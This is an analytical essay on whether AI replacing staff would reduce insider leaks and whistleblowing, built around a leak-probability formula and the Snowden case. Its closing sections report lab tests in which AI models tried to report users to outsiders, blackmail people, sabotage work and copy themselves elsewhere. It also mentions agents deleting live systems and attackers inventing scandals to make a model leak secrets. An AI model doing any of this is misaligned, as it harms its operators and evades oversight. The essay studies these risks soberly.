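Customer support went further on the second part of the test. The payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the assistant's first month. Klarna later started hiring people for support again because quality had suffered. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, which sells such agents, said in 2025 that AI had helped it cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Both companies let AI deal with customers directly, probably because a wrong answer usually affects one customer rather than a whole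 network.

Employment figures are less helpful. In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that between 2024 and 2034 jobs would fall by 4 percent for network and computer systems administrators and by 5 percent for customer service representatives, and grow by 15 percent for software developers and testers. But companies needed fewer administrators of their own well before AI agents could do the work, because they were moving their servers to cloud providers. The projected growth for developers also shows that a job can change early without shrinking.

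AI systems are therefore taking over monitoring and diagnosis early, at least at large technology companies, but not the privileged actions that made Snowden's position unusual. AI use is less widespread in administration than in programming, and AI has less freedom to act there than in customer support.

Comparing occupations may understate how much privileged access AI already has. Cursor and Kiro are programming tools, and neither PocketOS nor Amazon had set out to replace an administrator. The agents could delete live systems because they had access meant for people. A company can give AI an administrator's powers this way without deciding to, and a survey of administrators would not detect it.

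## Could an insider still expose an organisation whose systems AI runs?

An insider could still expose an organisation whose systems AI runs, as long as some people can read its secrets and take them out. A leak would become less likely as AI left fewer people in that position. Replacing analysts would reduce the likelihood much more than replacing administrators.

### How the number of insiders affects the risk

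Suppose that everyone who can read and remove an organisation's secrets has the same small chance, p, of leaking them in any one year. The chance that one person does not leak in a year is 1 − p. For there to be no leak, all n people must keep quiet in all t years, which has a probability of (1 − p)^(nt). The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

If p is 1 in 10,000, an invented figure, the chance of a leak over ten years is about 63 percent with 1,000 people and about 10 percent with 100. If the number of people changes partway through, the exponent is the total person-years of access. An organisation that has 1,000 such people for five years and 100 for the next five has a total of 5,500 person-years and a 42 percent chance of a leak, mostly because of the five years before the cut.

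The formula assumes that people decide independently and are all equally likely to leak. In practice, one person's example can influence another, as Thomas Drake's influenced Snowden. The chance of leaking also varies with what a person stands to lose or gain, as *Suspicious conspiracy theories* argues, citing Manning's punishment as a sign of what Snowden could expect.

The result may not change much if some people are more likely to leak than others. If exactly one of an organisation's 1,000 staff is determined to leak, and it keeps 100 of them at random, there is a 10 percent chance that the leaker is still there. But organisations would try to keep the people they trust most, which should lower the risk further if they judge well.

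### Estimating p from the NSA

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used real scandals to estimate p, aiming to show that a secret as big as a faked moon landing would have come out long ago. For the NSA's surveillance, he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff, took the secret to have lasted six years, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by then. That gave a minimum p of about 4 in a million, or one leak a year for every 244,000 people. (His formula differs slightly from the one above but gives nearly the same answer.) His estimate from a scandal over faulty forensic science at the FBI was 60 times as high.

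The formula gives these chances of a leak over ten years:

| Yearly chance per person | 10,000 people | 1,000 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 in a million (Grimes, NSA) | 34% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 (invented) | Over 99% | 63% | 10% |
| About 1 in 4,000 (Grimes, FBI) | Over 99% | 91% | 22% |

Critics have attacked both the headcount and the choice of cases. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, pointed out that 30,000 includes everyone at the NSA, even janitors, when perhaps only hundreds or tens of people were involved. If 300 people knew, p would be about 100 times as high. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objected that Grimes used only secrets that had come out. Nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so his p could instead be too high. Grimes acknowledged this but thought his generous headcounts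 more than made up for it.

Snowden's case makes the headcount look less unreasonable than Robbins suggests. Snowden found out about PRISM without running it, so the people who matter are all those who could have done the same. Anyone with a TS/SCI clearance, thousands of people in all, could read most of the documents he leaked, though far fewer could have removed them.

Grimes also made a mathematical mistake about groups that shrink over time. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader's comment on the journal's website, pointed out that some of his curves rose and then fell, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes accepted the point. The mistake did not affect his main results, which were for groups of constant size, and his later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, adds up the risk over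 time instead.

An estimate of p based on one leak is too uncertain to forecast the next one. The formula is more useful for comparing organisations of different sizes. When leaks are rare, an organisation with 90 percent fewer people has a roughly 90 percent lower chance of a leak, whatever the exact value of p.

### Administrators or analysts?

Automating administrators' work would have removed only a small share of the people who could read the files. The NSA had about 1,000 administrators in 2013. If 30,000 people could read the documents Snowden took, dismissing 900 administrators would have reduced that number by 3 percent. It would have had a larger effect on who could take files out, which Snowden could do largely because he was an administrator. But Manning, an analyst, and Reality Winner both took files out without administrator rights.

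Replacing analysts with AI as well would have removed many more readers, including many of the thousands who used Manning's database of war reports. The US military already uses AI more for analysis than for administration. Lawrence reported in October 2026 that an Army task force had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of AI agents, including network analysts, though this was only a plan.

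Until now, agencies have lost some of the benefits of sharing information when they let fewer people read it. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA began tagging sensitive documents so that only people who needed them could open them. Joel Brenner, a former NSA inspector general, warned in NPR's *Officials* (2013) that the agency had to get information quickly to those who needed it as well as protect it. AI could ease this conflict by looking for connections across every file while each employee saw only a few. An agency could then enforce need-to-know without missing as much as agencies did before September 11, 2001. Someone would still have to read the original files to check an important finding.

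AI could also keep a secret programme small from the start. Ross notes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments like Grimes's do not rule out small conspiracies that never need new members. A programme that once needed hundreds of analysts and engineers might need only a few people to direct the software.

Those few people could still talk. They would include senior officials, the staff who check the AI's work and probably employees of the company that supplies it. In 2026, an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room pleaded not guilty. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) said the case showed that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. Senior people, however, usually have more to lose than Manning did at 22 or Snowden at 29, so they may be less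 likely to leak.

### Staff as a check on their leaders

Fewer potential leakers also means fewer people who might expose wrongdoing. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that in at least 90 percent of its cases the whistleblower worked for the organisation at fault. The study covers only whistleblowing, so it leaves out wrongdoing that journalists or researchers discovered. But outsiders often lack proof. The researchers who first suspected a trapdoor in Dual_EC had none until Snowden's files appeared.

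Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and that those people sometimes refuse. In 1973, for example, the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. In their view, leaders who replaced their staff with AI systems loyal only to them would no longer need anyone's cooperation and would have no employees to blow the whistle.

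The report says AI systems are unlikely to be this loyal by default, since there will be pressure to make them follow the law. But it warns that leaders may push for obedience anyway, especially in a crisis, and that developers may struggle to specify what an AI system should do when an order might be illegal. In one scenario, a popular president puts AI throughout the government with minimal legal checks. The report concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts and has replaced staff in key institutions, which goes far beyond the mostly supervised agents that US agencies have described.

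The proposed safeguard, AI that obeys the law, would be more useful against a coup than against the surveillance Snowden exposed. A coup is plainly illegal, but the FISA Court had repeatedly approved the bulk collection of phone records, so an AI system that followed the law as the government understood it would have continued collecting them. Snowden disclosed the programme because he thought the approved rules were wrong.

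O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, apply the argument to leaks. They group Snowden's disclosures with the Pentagon Papers and the exposure of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib. They expect that government AI will by default not blow the whistle, because engineers will have to design it to protect secrets. Officials may therefore give AI their most controversial work. If they did, the number of human witnesses to that work would fall faster than the number of staff, and the formula would understate the loss.

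Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a related point about civil servants in Schneier on Security's *AI and Civil Service Purges*. A president's order often has little effect until thousands of officials change what they do, so their numbers and long service slow down sudden changes. If AI replaced them, a leader could redirect a welfare or immigration agency by changing one instruction. The essay is about officials' discretion, not leaks. Slowing down a lawful policy is harder to defend than exposing an unlawful one because, as Schneier and Sanders accept, faster change could also help a new government do what voters elected it to do.

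### The case for fewer leaks

The access that lets someone expose wrongdoing also lets a spy steal secrets. Pistillo and colleagues' memo on AI as an insider risk lists Snowden and Manning alongside Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Moscow, and Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba. The formula applies to all of them, because p includes every reason for passing on secrets. An agency can't remove only the spies, and a spy may do damage for years before anyone notices.

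Many secrets also deserve protection, such as the names of Afghans who had helped coalition troops. This is a good reason to want fewer leaks as large as Manning's or Snowden's, but a weaker reason to welcome the loss of an insider who would have disclosed a single unlawful order.

AI could also give official overseers better evidence than human staff do, because developers can record each instruction an AI system receives and each file it opens. O'Keefe and colleagues ask, as open research questions, whether government AI could automatically report abuses to Congress, comply with subpoenas and court orders, or be audited by other AI systems without revealing secrets.

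Complete logs might have revealed sooner that the NSA was misdescribing its phone-records searches to the FISA Court, or that the FBI was not counting some of its searches for Americans. But logs are useful only to people who are allowed to read them and free to act on them. Senator Wyden knew about the phone-records programme but could not tell the public. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) also describes the "double black box", law professor Ashley Deeks's term for AI that nobody can fully explain inside a programme that outsiders cannot see. Logs could therefore show an inspector or judge that rules had been broken, but they would not let the public object to secret rules that everyone was following.

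### AI systems as insiders

Replacing people with AI does not reduce p to zero, because an AI system can disclose secrets too. Pistillo, of the testing organisation Apollo Research, and his co-authors define an insider risk by authorised access and by actions that could damage national security, whether deliberate or not. AI models on classified networks have that access. In laboratory tests, models have tried to report their users' apparent wrongdoing to outsiders, blackmail people, sabotage work and copy themselves elsewhere, though they may not do so in real use.

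Most insider-threat rules were written for people, so programmes for vetting and watching insiders may not cover AI. The memo recommends testing models in the setting where an agency will use them, monitoring them continuously, and limiting the harm they could do if they evaded both. Apollo has an interest in more testing, but the rules do have this gap.

The leak formula works badly for AI systems because it assumes that each insider leaks independently of the others. Copies of one model are much more alike than human employees, who have different histories and opinions, so a situation that leads one copy to disclose a secret could lead many others to do the same. An agency that replaced 1,000 analysts with copies of one model might have fewer leaks, but a single flaw could expose far more.

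Some researchers have considered deliberately letting AI systems report wrongdoing. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) points out that an AI agent serves at least two parties, its developer and its user, and could report on either. The paper warns that attackers could exploit such a channel to extract privileged information. Davidson and colleagues note that AI systems usually know less than people about their circumstances and are easier to fool, so someone might invent a scandal to make a model reveal real secrets. Reporting to an inspector general would be safer than reporting to a journalist, because someone with a security clearance could check the facts before anything left the agency, but it would depend on the same officials who handled complaints before Snowden.
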